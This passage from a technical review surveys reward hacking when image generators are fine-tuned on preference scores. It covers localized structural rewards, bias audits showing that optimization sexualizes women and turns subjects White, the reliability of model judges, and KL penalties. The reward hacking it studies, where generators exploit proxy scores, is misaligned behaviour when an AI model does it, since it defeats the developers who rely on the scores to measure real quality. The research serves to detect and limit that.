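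Developers can add checks for tricks they already know about. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes checks that look for a specific fault in a single image, such as garbled text that nobody requested. Other checks compare the image with the base model's output for the same prompt, to catch drift that a single image wouldn't reveal.

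### Scoring each part of the image

Li and colleagues replace the single reward for a whole image with one for each location. They trained a model called ARGUS to draw boxes around structural faults, using 585,000 training images that annotators had labelled. The reward for image $i$ at position $(h,w)$ is

$$R_i^{(h,w)} = R_i^{\text{base}} - \lambda_i M_i^{(h,w)},$$

where $R_i^{\text{base}}$ is an ordinary score for the whole image, $M_i^{(h,w)}$ is high inside a box and fades to zero outside it, and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the penalty. The method then calculates an advantage at each position by comparing the images in the group.

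That comparison makes little sense if a position shows a hand in one image and sky in another. The images in a group therefore share the early denoising steps, which fix the layout, and random noise enters only near the end. Matching patches then shift by about 2 pixels on average, compared with more than 15 when noise enters throughout. Without the shared steps, 70.3% of images passed the structural test, down from 85.6%.

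Li and colleagues tested the method on FLUX.1-dev with a separate fault detector, HumanRefiner. It found no anomalies in 42.2% of the base model's images, 44.5% after ordinary Flow-GRPO and 74.8% after training with local rewards. In a blind comparison with the base model, experts preferred the locally trained model 82.5% of the time and the ordinary Flow-GRPO model 42.1% of the time. The experts were told to put structure first, so these figures don't measure overall appeal.

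The local reward could also teach a generator to hide difficult body parts. Li and colleagues therefore used test prompts that require those parts to be visible, and counted an image as a failure if it omitted or concealed them. They also gave ARGUS extra training images of normal hands and limbs so that it wouldn't learn to flag every hand as a fault.

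## How preference scores change the people in the images

A shift in who gets depicted is easy to miss because each picture can look fine by itself. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, compared images of people before and after optimisation. Optimising for some scores sexualised women, and optimising for others turned most Black subjects White, although the prompts specified neither change.

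### Following one image as its score rises

The audit uses *ReNO*, which adjusts only the starting noise. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three one-step generators (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) and took 100 steps of gradient ascent on one score at a time. This is harsher than *ReNO*'s normal use, which combines several scores and takes at most 50 steps.

Moving the noise can change the person in the picture for reasons unrelated to taste. As a control, the paper also optimises Incompression, a score computed from the amount of fine detail in the image. In the main text the score rewards fine detail, but the formula in the supplement penalises it. Neither version uses training data, so the score can't have learned a preference for any group.

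### Sexualised images, mainly of women

The first set of prompts described full-body photos of a male or female person, often doing something ordinary such as riding a bike or holding a book. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a classifier to sort the images into four levels of sexual content, then counted the images at every level except "neutral".

PickScore had the largest effect. It raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. (The paper writes "19%" and "7%", but both figures are differences between two rates.) The classifier's lowest flagged level may include fairly mild images, so a second measure is useful. The share of the visible person that was bare body skin also rose, and the increase was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. In the published examples, people lose their clothes as the score rises.

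The audit doesn't trace the cause, but PickScore's training dataset, Pick-a-Pic, is a plausible source. An earlier study, which Abdel Magid and colleagues cite, found child sexual abuse material in it.

### Changes of race and gender

Each prompt in the second set named one of 15 occupations and left out race and gender, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The generators seldom produce a varied group of people for such prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that would produce, say, an Asian female doctor from the same prompt. The search often failed, so the 1,800 starting images include 1,114 of White subjects but only 78 of Latino subjects.

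The researchers used CLIP to compare each image with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. They gave each image the label of the group whose average was closest. The table shows the percentage of images from each starting group that were labelled White after optimisation.

| Score maximised | Asian at start | Black at start | Latino at start | White at start |
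|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 78.4 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 63.6 |
| Incompression (control) | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 90.3 |

HPS and ImageReward changed more than 80% of Black subjects to White, compared with about 10% for the control. PickScore, which sexualised women the most, changed Black and Latino subjects to White no more often than the control did.

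ImageReward also changed 38.6% of female subjects to male (given as "more than 39%" in the paper's introduction), but only 9.6% of male subjects to female. For CLIP the figures were 25.8% and 13.4%, and for the control 8.8% and 3.1%. The two rates were closer for HPS, at 16.2% and 12.6%.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then reversed the objective to push each score down. With HPS, 16.2% of White subjects became Black and 11.7% became Asian, as expected if the score favours White faces. But 23.6% of Black subjects still became White. The starting noise was chosen to overcome the generators' tendencies, so disturbing it in any direction may let those tendencies return. The control is meant to measure this effect, but it may alter the composition less than HPS does. The generators' tendencies therefore probably explain some of the 86.1% in the table, though the gap between 86.1% and 23.6% is too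 large for them to be the main explanation.

The classifier is another source of error. Like HPS and PickScore, it relies on CLIP, and lighting could affect its labels. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, found that HPS v2 gives higher scores to brightly lit images, so the classifier might sometimes put a brighter picture of the same person in a different category.

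### Scoring people who differ only in race or gender

The second half of the audit looks for the cause in the scores themselves. It uses three collections of matched images (CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS), in which the people differ mainly in race or gender. For each score and prompt, Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted the regression

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \text{error},$$

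where $s$ is the score, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score depended only on image quality and the match with the prompt, the three coefficients for race and gender would be close to zero. They also ranked the images in each matched set by score and averaged the ranks for each racial group.

HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". Like the preference for saturated colours, this preference hardly depends on the prompt, which is consistent with the drift towards White faces. The bias of VQAScore, which measures a vision-language model's confidence that an image matches the prompt, does depend on the wording. VQAScore ranked White subjects highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

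Prompts that named a job produced the largest gender gaps, making up 27.4 of the top 30 on average across the scores. The gaps followed US labour statistics, with male faces scoring higher for jobs that mostly men do and female faces for jobs that mostly women do. But the pattern favoured male faces, which also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do. The effect was smaller in SocialCounterfactuals than in CausalFace's plain portraits, apparently because uniforms and workplace backgrounds weaken it.

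A score that has learned how often nurses are women may be using a real pattern, but that pattern is irrelevant to whether a picture of a male nurse is good. Maximising the score pushes the model to draw every nurse as a woman, just as it turns a mild preference for vivid colour into vivid colour in every image.

The racial ranking is less certain than the link with occupations, because the matched images also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background, and synthetic images can mislead. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Mingyang Xu (2026) varied only the lightness of the skin in each image and used each score to pick the best of four versions. On a standard skin-tone scale, the HPS v2 picks shifted 14.3 degrees darker for synthetic faces but 4.3 degrees lighter for real photographs. The ImageReward picks did not shift significantly for either. Race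 involves more than skin lightness, and Xu writes that these results neither confirm nor refute the audit.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a different order of racial preference from Abdel Magid and colleagues. They used FLUX to generate images of people doing everyday things, then scored them against prompts that said only "a person". HPS v2 gave White people slightly less than an equal share of its preference and favoured Middle Eastern people most, while v2.1 favoured Latino people. The differences were all small. The group a score favours can therefore depend on the images and prompts. It may also depend on the version of HPS, which Abdel Magid and colleagues don't specify.

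### When training changes the generator

Fine-tuning averages a score's effect over many prompts, so its results may differ from those of optimising the noise for a single image. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a video generator on three preference scores, using each score's gradient on the video frames. They then used three vision-language models to label the people in the videos.

The table converts their published bias measures into percentages. The prompts for the first column gave the person's ethnicity but not their gender, and the prompts for the other two columns used only "a person".

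| Video generator | Men | White people | Ethnic groups that appeared, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90 | 89 | 4 |
| Tuned on HPS v2 | 96 | 87 | 2 |
| Tuned on HPS v2.1 | 61 | 93 | 2 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 69 | 88 | 5 |

Tuning with HPS v2 increased the share of men in the output, while tuning with v2.1 increased the share of women. This matches their scores on still images, where v2 rated men 0.60 standard deviations above women and v2.1 rated women 0.10 above men. The v2.1 bias towards women made the output more balanced only because the untuned generator produced so many men.

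The percentages in the table suggest that HPS v2.1 increased the dominance of White people, although Cai and colleagues conclude that it reduced it. Some of the published values are possible only if the measure compares each group with an equal split among the groups that appeared. The number of groups fell from four to two, so the measure dropped even though the share of White people rose. That share also started at 89%, so the experiment had little room to show the kind of change that the audit found.

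Cai and colleagues also trained two reward models, one on image pairs labelled so that the woman always won and the other on pairs labelled so that the man always won. Tuning the generator on the first reward lowered the share of men in its images from 90% to 65%, and tuning on the second raised it to 98%. This is good evidence that a bias in the labels can pass through the score into the generator.

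Still-image generators show similar changes. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) used DRaFT to tune a small generator of celebrity portraits on PickScore. After tuning, the same seeds produced faces that were younger and more often female, and non-White faces commonly became White. The audit had found little sign of that last effect in PickScore, at least for Black and Latino subjects.

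None of these experiments measured race or gender after GRPO training of an image generator. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that such training can amplify demographic biases in CLIP-based scores. The paper's method finds the directions in the score's internal features that correspond to perceived demographics and removes them before computing the reward.

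### Attractive faces, even when the prompt says otherwise

Mannering and colleagues trace part of the change in faces to a preference for attractive people. They showed 47 participants sets of four faces and said that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even when comparing two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image. This tendency was weaker when the researchers asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference.

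Preference scores tend to favor attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits. Attractiveness correlated more strongly than any other attribute with HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). For ImageReward the correlation was only 0.30, and it disappeared when the caption described the image in detail. ImageReward's annotators gave separate ratings before ranking the images, which may have drawn their attention away from looks. Untuned CLIP showed no such preference, so the bias probably came from the human choices used for tuning.

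The bias can override the prompt. When Mannering and colleagues prompted PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face", its images averaged 0.15 on a scale of predicted attractiveness from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of noise optimisation on HPS v2.1, they averaged 0.87. The HPS score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the images matched the prompt less well. The attractiveness predictor is only 81% accurate on held-out portraits, but a change this large is unlikely to be a measurement error.

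### Other pictures that are meant to look bad

Photographers blur images on purpose, and painters use clashing colours. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether preference scores penalise such choices even when the prompt asks for them. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add qualities that annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting or missing detail. They generated one image from each original caption and one from its altered version. They then checked whether each score was higher for the image that better fitted the altered prompt, as judged by a vision-language model. That model's judgments agreed well with people's (kappa = 0.80).

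| Score | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP, untuned | 96.5 |
| CLIP, untuned | 91.3 |
| PickScore | 85.1 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 |

BLIP and CLIP did well, so the prompts weren't too difficult for networks of this kind. Tuning on human preferences made the scores worse at the task, and HPSv3 chose the conventionally attractive image more often than the one requested. This may be partly because HPSv3's training pairs required strict agreement, and unusual tastes are likely to cause disagreement.

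Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 55% for ImageReward and 96% for BLIP. HPSv3 also scored clean generated substitutes an average of 5.9 points higher than real photographs that were deliberately blurred, grainy or badly exposed, even though the prompts described the photographs' style.

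The effect on trained generators varies. Guo and colleagues tested a FLUX model that DanceGRPO had tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, prompts that asked for unattractive qualities produced images that fit the request no better than images from prompts that left those qualities out. This failure rate was significantly higher than the base model's. The tuned model also had trouble drawing angry, frightened or sad faces but drew happy ones well. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore made more conventionally attractive images than its base model for the same prompts, but it did not follow those prompts significantly less often.

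## What human judges and held-out scores reveal

A rising reward counts as hacking only if the images get worse by some other standard. The most direct test is to show people images from before and after training, but few of the experiments so far have done this. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts compare Stable Diffusion 3 with versions of it tuned with Flow-GRPO on PickScore and on OCR accuracy.

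### What the experts saw

Training on PickScore raised the model's average score from 21.70 to 22.82. For two images that far apart, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one 75% of the time. Training on OCR accuracy raised it from 0.58 to 0.91.

For each pair of images, the experts picked a winner separately for aesthetics (visual appeal and composition), alignment (match with the prompt) and quality (fidelity, coherent structure and freedom from artifacts). The PickScore model lost to the untuned model on quality, and the OCR model lost on both quality and aesthetics.

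The Flow-GRPO runs that the experts judged almost certainly had no KL penalty. Mao and colleagues don't say so directly, but their separate runs with a penalty reached only 21.84 on PickScore and 0.80 on OCR accuracy. The missing penalty largely reconciles the study with Liu and colleagues' report of very little hacking, which concerned runs with the penalty.

Mao and colleagues' experts found that quality dropped after training on OCR accuracy, which matches the fall in all the held-out scores in Liu and colleagues' run without a penalty. The experts also found a drop in quality after training on PickScore. But in Liu and colleagues' unpenalised PickScore run, the held-out scores, including DeQA, rose, and the only damage they reported was a loss of variety.

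The two studies might disagree because they used different runs and prompts. But DeQA scores could also have failed to reflect a real loss of quality. The experts counted coherent structure as part of quality, and in the test by Hong and colleagues, DeQA did no better than chance at telling clean objects from distorted ones.

The size of the human study is unclear. The main text describes 12 experts, 100 prompts for each reward setting and ten comparisons between models, for a total of 12,000 judgments. The appendix describes 100 questions, each answered by three experts, for a total of 300. If the 300 judgments were divided evenly, each comparison would have 30, and a 70% win rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%. But one of the published win rates is 85.3%, which no number of wins out of 30 can give, so the larger total is more plausible.

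The three questions matter more than the exact total because, if the experts had only said which image they preferred, a gain in appeal could have hidden a loss of structure. The study also could not detect whether a model gives the same picture for every seed, because each question showed only one image from each model.

### A scorer that keeps learning

Mao and colleagues noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many high-quality images. Their remedy, Adv-GRPO, uses such images to correct the scorer during training. They generated eight reference images for each prompt with Qwen-Image, a newer and stronger generator. When the model's own images outscore the references on average, Adv-GRPO treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to tell the two sets apart. The retraining minimises

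$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}})\big)\big],$$

where $R$ is the scorer's output, $x_{\text{ref}}$ a reference image and $x_{\text{gen}}$ a generated one. A generated image that scores 0.9 adds 2.3 to this loss, and one that scores 0.5 adds only 0.7, so retraining pushes the scores of generated images down. Suppose the generator has been raising its score with extra saturation. If the references are less saturated, the scorer can use saturation to recognise generated images, and the trick stops paying.

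OCR accuracy is a fixed rule, so it can't be retrained this way. For that task, Mao and colleagues instead mixed the OCR reward with the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference, so the OCR results don't test an adversarial reward.

A third version replaces the original score with the output of a small classifier that learns to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The classifier runs on top of DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without captions and whose weights stay fixed. The score for the whole image makes up 70% of the reward, and the score for a random selection of patches makes up the other 30%. The classifier gets ten updates for every update of the generator.

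| Adv-GRPO version | Compared with | Question | Adv-GRPO wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 70.0 |
| Retrained PickScore | Untuned model | Aesthetics | 72.6 |
| OCR plus similarity | Flow-GRPO on OCR | Aesthetics | 85.3 |
| OCR plus similarity | Untuned model | Alignment | 77.6 |
| DINO | Untuned model | Aesthetics | 72.4 |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO on similarity to references | Quality | 66.3 |
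| DINO | Flow-GRPO on similarity to references | Aesthetics | 75.2 |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 93.5 |

The paper's introduction presents the 70.0% as a result for aesthetics, but the abstract and the results section give it as a result for quality. The abstract's other figure, 72.4%, is for the DINO version and uses a different baseline, the untuned model.

Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO nearly tie on the training rewards, scoring 22.78 and 22.82 on PickScore and 0.91 each on OCR accuracy. The experts still had clear preferences between them, so the reward scores no longer indicated which images were better. Adv-GRPO also did worse than the untuned model on some measures. Its PickScore version gained in aesthetics but lost in quality, and its OCR version gained in alignment but lost slightly in aesthetics.

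The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against PickScore. The DINO version's average PickScore is 21.90, 0.92 points below the Flow-GRPO model's, so PickScore predicts that people would choose the Flow-GRPO image 72% of the time. The experts judging quality chose the DINO image 93.5% of the time. PickScore predicts overall preference rather than quality, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but the wording of the question is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

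### How much of the gain is imitation

A generator trained to make images indistinguishable from Qwen-Image's will improve partly because Qwen-Image is the stronger model. In the human study by Kamath and colleagues, Qwen-Image followed GenEval's prompts far more reliably than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The DINO version raised Stable Diffusion 3's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69 and its OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 without any reward for counting or spelling, as one would expect if it had learned some of Qwen-Image's skill.

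Mao and colleagues also show that the method can copy a style. With anime pictures as references, it turned Stable Diffusion 3 into an anime generator. The classifier learns only what distinguishes the references from the generator's output, so it has no independent standard for a good image.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 directly on the reference images worked less well than training with the classifier. The fine-tuned model scored 21.60 on PickScore, slightly below the untuned model, and experts preferred the DINO version more than 70% of the time for both quality and aesthetics. Even so, the classifier may be training the model to resemble Qwen-Image. Using references from a generator no better than the one in training would test this, but Mao and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

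Their reward curves also raise doubt, because the generated images scored higher than the references throughout training. By the study's own rule, that signals possible hacking for the entire run. Either the rule is too sensitive, or the scorer never caught up with the generator.

### Why held-out scores rise together

Most papers check their results with held-out scores instead of human judges. *OP-GRPO* (2026), which makes Flow-GRPO training more efficient, uses the usual ones: an aesthetic predictor and DeQA for image quality, and ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward for human preference. The paper calls these "unseen metrics" and treats them as evidence that the gains extend beyond the training reward.

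A score can be unseen in training without being independent of the reward. The simple model used earlier for choosing the best of 16 images shows how much this matters. Let the training reward be $q + e_1$ and the held-out score $q + e_2$, where $q$ is true quality and the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ have the same variance $\sigma_e^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. When selection raises the training reward by one point, the held-out score rises on average by

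$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

while true quality rises by only $\sigma_q^2/(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2)$.

If $\sigma_q = 0.5$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, as for a group of similar images, quality rises by 0.2 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, the held-out score also rises by 0.2. If their correlation is 0.6, the held-out score rises by 0.68, more than three times the real improvement. Averaging five such scores still gives 0.68, because averaging removes only the errors that the scores don't share.

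Nobody has published these correlations for images from tuned generators, but there are good reasons to expect preference scores to correlate highly. PickScore and HPS v2 were both fine-tuned from CLIP, and their annotators shared some tastes. Ba and colleagues found the same bias against richly detailed images in scores built on CLIP and on BLIP, so a different starting network doesn't guarantee independence. In *GRPO-Guard*, the gold score rose even as training on PickScore distorted bodies, and Wang, Liang and colleagues describe the reward hacking with PickScore as "relatively minor" in the paper's supplement.

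A falling held-out score is more informative than a rising one. If a score shares the reward's bias, hacking tends to push it up, so a drop means the images got worse in some other way, by enough to outweigh the bias. A rise may come from better images or from the shared bias, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Asking one question at a time

UniGenBench showed damage from training on HPS v2 that the held-out scores did not, perhaps because it uses a vision-language model to check whether the image meets each requirement in the prompt instead of grading the image overall. A general preference for glossy pictures therefore has less effect on the score.

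*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which has 600 prompts with up to ten requirements each. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers yes or no for each requirement and gives a reason. To test these answers, five people judged 1,200 cases, 120 from each of ten generators. Each case consisted of an image, its prompt and one requirement, and their majority verdict was the reference.

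Gemini agreed with the annotators' majority in 86% of cases, while a single annotator agreed with the majority of the other four in 94.8%. Gemini's rate is only slightly better than the 82.7% that a judge would get by always answering yes, because the images met the requirement in 992 of the 1,200 cases. The published error counts show how often each model detected a failure.

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Real failures caught (%) | Met requirements wrongly failed (%) |
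|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 82.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 65 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87 | 67 | 9 |

Gemini missed about a third of the failures that people saw. When it did report a failure, people agreed only 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.53 for Gemini and only 0.21 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that many benchmarks use as their judge.

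These errors matter less when ranking generators. Gemini's ranking of the ten generators correlated with the human ranking at 0.96, and even Qwen's reached 0.90. But the generators were far apart, since people passed 94.2% of the cases from the best and 60.8% from the worst. A check for reward hacking usually compares two versions of one generator, which may differ by only two or three points.

At that scale, the judge's bias could decide the result. Gemini scored every generator lower than people did, by 0.8 to 5.0 points. The gap was largest for FLUX.2-dev, which ranked fourth with people and sixth with Gemini. With 120 cases for each generator, 5.0 points is a net difference of six cases, so chance may explain much of it. But if the judge scores some styles more harshly than others, a tuned model could gain or lose points by changing its style.

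The accuracy also varies with the type of question. Gemini agreed with people on 90% of style questions and 80% of those that required logical reasoning. People also disagreed with each other more on the types of question where Gemini agreed with them less, so some of the error reflects unclear cases. Wang, Li and colleagues attributed 21% of the disagreements to borderline visual evidence and 12.5% to subjective or vague criteria.

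### Making the judge show its evidence

The *GenOlympiad* benchmark breaks hard questions into smaller ones. For a prompt that asks for 23 dice adding up to 131, Gemini 2.5 Flash helps place a box around each die, checks the boxes, and repeats the process if any are wrong. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers on the dice.

Hu and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with those of 41 people on 365 questions, each answered by three people. The automatic verdicts matched the majority 95.3% of the time. On 117 hard questions that called for such evidence, asking the model directly gave 68.4% agreement. Drawing the boxes or lines first raised agreement to 91.5% without retraining the judge.

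The 95.3% isn't directly comparable with the 86% from *UniGenBench++*, because the questions and images differ and Hu and colleagues don't correct for chance. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 and found that any two of the three judges agreed on more than 96% of the questions. This rules out a peculiarity of one model as the explanation, but all three could still make the same mistakes.

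If the judge can't locate an object after several attempts, the benchmark drops the task instead of failing the image, so a hacked generator that draws malformed or merged objects might have its worst images excluded. Across 25 models, the rate of dropped tasks had a correlation of −0.92 with the score, meaning that weaker generators tend to lose more of their tasks. Each image also takes about 60 calls to the judge, which is practical for a final test but much less so inside a training loop that scores thousands of images.

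Neither benchmark detects changes that no question covers. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws pictures by writing web page code, scored highest on *GenOlympiad*. It met all the requirements in 40.5% of the scored tasks, against 14.9% for the image generator GPT-Image-2.5. On a separate 10-point scale for aesthetics, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.61 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 5.51. A generator could likewise get every object right while its images turned dark or flat, as they did in the runs on UnifiedReward and GenEval.

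### Judging two images side by side

Questions about overall appeal are harder to break into parts. A vision-language model answers them better when it is given both images at once, as people usually are in such studies. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on human preferences between generated images, giving them the images either together or one at a time.

| Judge | Scoring each image alone (%) | Comparing the pair (%) |
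|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 48.2 | 54.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 50.7 | 61.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2 | 67.0 |

The paper's headline figures are higher. Accuracy rose by over 20%, and correlation with a public leaderboard of human votes rose from 0.36 to 0.86. Both figures come from image editing, where the judge can check whether a specific change was made. For images generated from text alone, even the best judge's judgments in the table differed from people's a third of the time.

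Comparing pairs also makes the verdicts more repeatable. Li, Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on the same images and measured agreement between the runs, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 when the model scored images separately and 0.86 when it compared pairs. If a judge's verdicts vary between runs, a small difference between a base model and its tuned version may disappear when the evaluation is repeated.

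Part of the problem is that the models sometimes describe an error correctly in their written explanation but leave the score unchanged, as Khan and colleagues found when they inserted errors into good images. A person who reads the explanations can therefore find damage that isn't reflected in the scores.

Model judges can reduce the need for human judgments, but checking those judges also takes many human judgments. In *UniGenBench++*, 100 to 200 cases were too few to reliably recover the human ranking of the ten generators, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.73. Reaching 0.90 or more took 600 to 800 cases, or 3,000 to 4,000 individual judgments with five annotators per case.

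## Penalties, mixed rewards and early stopping

A developer who has no better reward than GenEval or HPS can still limit how strongly the model is optimized for it. The usual method is a KL penalty, but researchers disagree about how much it helps.

### What the KL penalty measures

For a flow-matching model, Liu and colleagues write the penalty at one denoising step as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,k_t^2\,\Delta t\;\|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2, \qquad k_t = \frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{(1-t)\,\sigma_t}{2t}.$$

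Here $v_\theta$ and $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the velocities that the tuned model and the base model predict from the same noisy image, $\Delta t$ is the step size, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much noise the sampler adds. Liu and colleagues use $\sigma_t = 0.7\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which makes $k_t^2$ about $3.16\,(1-t)/t$. For steps of equal size, the same change in velocity is therefore penalized 81 times as heavily at $t = 0.1$, when the image is nearly finished, as at $t = 0.9$, when it is mostly noise. As a result, the penalty limits changes to fine detail much more than changes to the layout, which takes shape in the early steps.

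The penalty formula does not measure image quality. Drawing a fourth giraffe and replacing the savanna with a blank wall both raise the penalty because both change the predicted velocities.

*GARDO* uses a standard result to show where penalised training would end up if it ran to its optimum. For any two images,

$$O_{\mathrm{tuned}} = O_{\mathrm{base}}\; e^{\,g/\beta},$$

where $O_{\mathrm{base}}$ is how many times as often the base model makes the first image as the second, $O_{\mathrm{tuned}}$ is the same ratio for the tuned model, and $g$ is the first image's lead in proxy reward. Suppose the base model makes a detailed photo 100 times as often as a flat drawing. If the two get the same reward, the tuned model keeps that ratio. If the drawing scores 0.2 more and $\beta$ is 0.1, the photo is still about 14 times as common. With $\beta = 0.04$, the drawing becomes the more common of the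 two.

The penalty should therefore work well against damage that earns no reward, such as a background that fades because the reward doesn't account for it. But training will still favor a shortcut that raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

### Prevention or delay

Liu and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ until the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training. If the penalty only slowed training, penalised and unpenalised runs that reached the same reward score would produce equally damaged images. The damage differed in their GenEval runs, so they conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping.

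Liang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They write that when penalised and unpenalised runs reach comparable rewards, the images show "qualitatively similar hacking behavior", so the penalty mainly changes how long training takes. They give no penalty coefficient, held-out scores or human judgments for this comparison. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they train with a pass-or-fail GenEval reward, without classifier-free guidance, and with a second network that predicts the final reward from each noisy state.

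*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on OCR accuracy, one with a KL penalty and one without, at checkpoints with nearly equal rewards (0.845 and 0.846). ImageReward fell from 1.13 for the base model to 1.03 with the penalty and 0.80 without it. The penalty may not explain the whole gap between the two trained models, because the unpenalised run also started all the images in a group from the same noise.

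*GARDO* reports a longer comparison with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the velocity prediction directly and doesn't need the probability of each step. The reward was GenEval. Diversity is the average distance between images of the same prompt, measured on features from the vision network DINOv3.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic predictor | Diversity |
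|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 4.23 | 11.78 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 4.87 | 13.87 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 4.55 | 13.70 |

Continuing the penalised run from 400 to 1,200 steps raised GenEval from 0.72 to 0.90 and lowered every held-out measure. PickScore ended almost as low as in the unpenalised run, as Liang and colleagues would expect. But HPSv3 stayed above the base model's level, whereas it fell by 4 points without the penalty. The penalty did little to preserve variety, since both runs lost more than a third of it.

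These results rule out the strong reading of Liang and colleagues' claim, that the penalty makes no difference at equal reward. They still allow a weaker reading, that some of the damage is tied to the reward and returns as the reward rises. How much returns probably depends on how often the shortcut earns reward, which may be more often with pass-or-fail scoring than with partial credit.

*iADD* (2026) makes the kind of comparison the dispute needs, measuring diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. A KL penalty reduced reward hacking but did not match the paper's own method, which has no penalty. Because the two methods also optimise differently, the experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

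### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO, a method from the paper of the same name, penalises only the images that the proxy probably overrates, because penalising images that the proxy scores correctly has no benefit.

To find them, GARDO compares the proxy with two other scores, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. These scores have different scales, so the method converts each into a win rate $w$, the share of the batch that an image beats. Its uncertainty measure is

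$$U(x_i) = w\big(\tilde r(x_i)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(\hat r_1(x_i)) + w(\hat r_2(x_i))\big],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward and $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the two other scores. If an image beats 90% of the batch on OCR accuracy but only 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward, its uncertainty is $0.90 - 0.25 = 0.65$. The measure is high only when the proxy is the more generous judge.

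The KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.04$, then applies to the most uncertain 10% of images. This share rises during training when the batch's average uncertainty is higher than in any of the last 20 rounds, and falls when it is lower than in any of them. The rule seems meant to detect when the proxy becomes less reliable, but as printed it can't. Without ties, win rates have the same average for every score, so the average uncertainty is always zero. It changes only when images tie, which happens often with OCR accuracy and GenEval but is weak evidence of whether the proxy has become less reliable.

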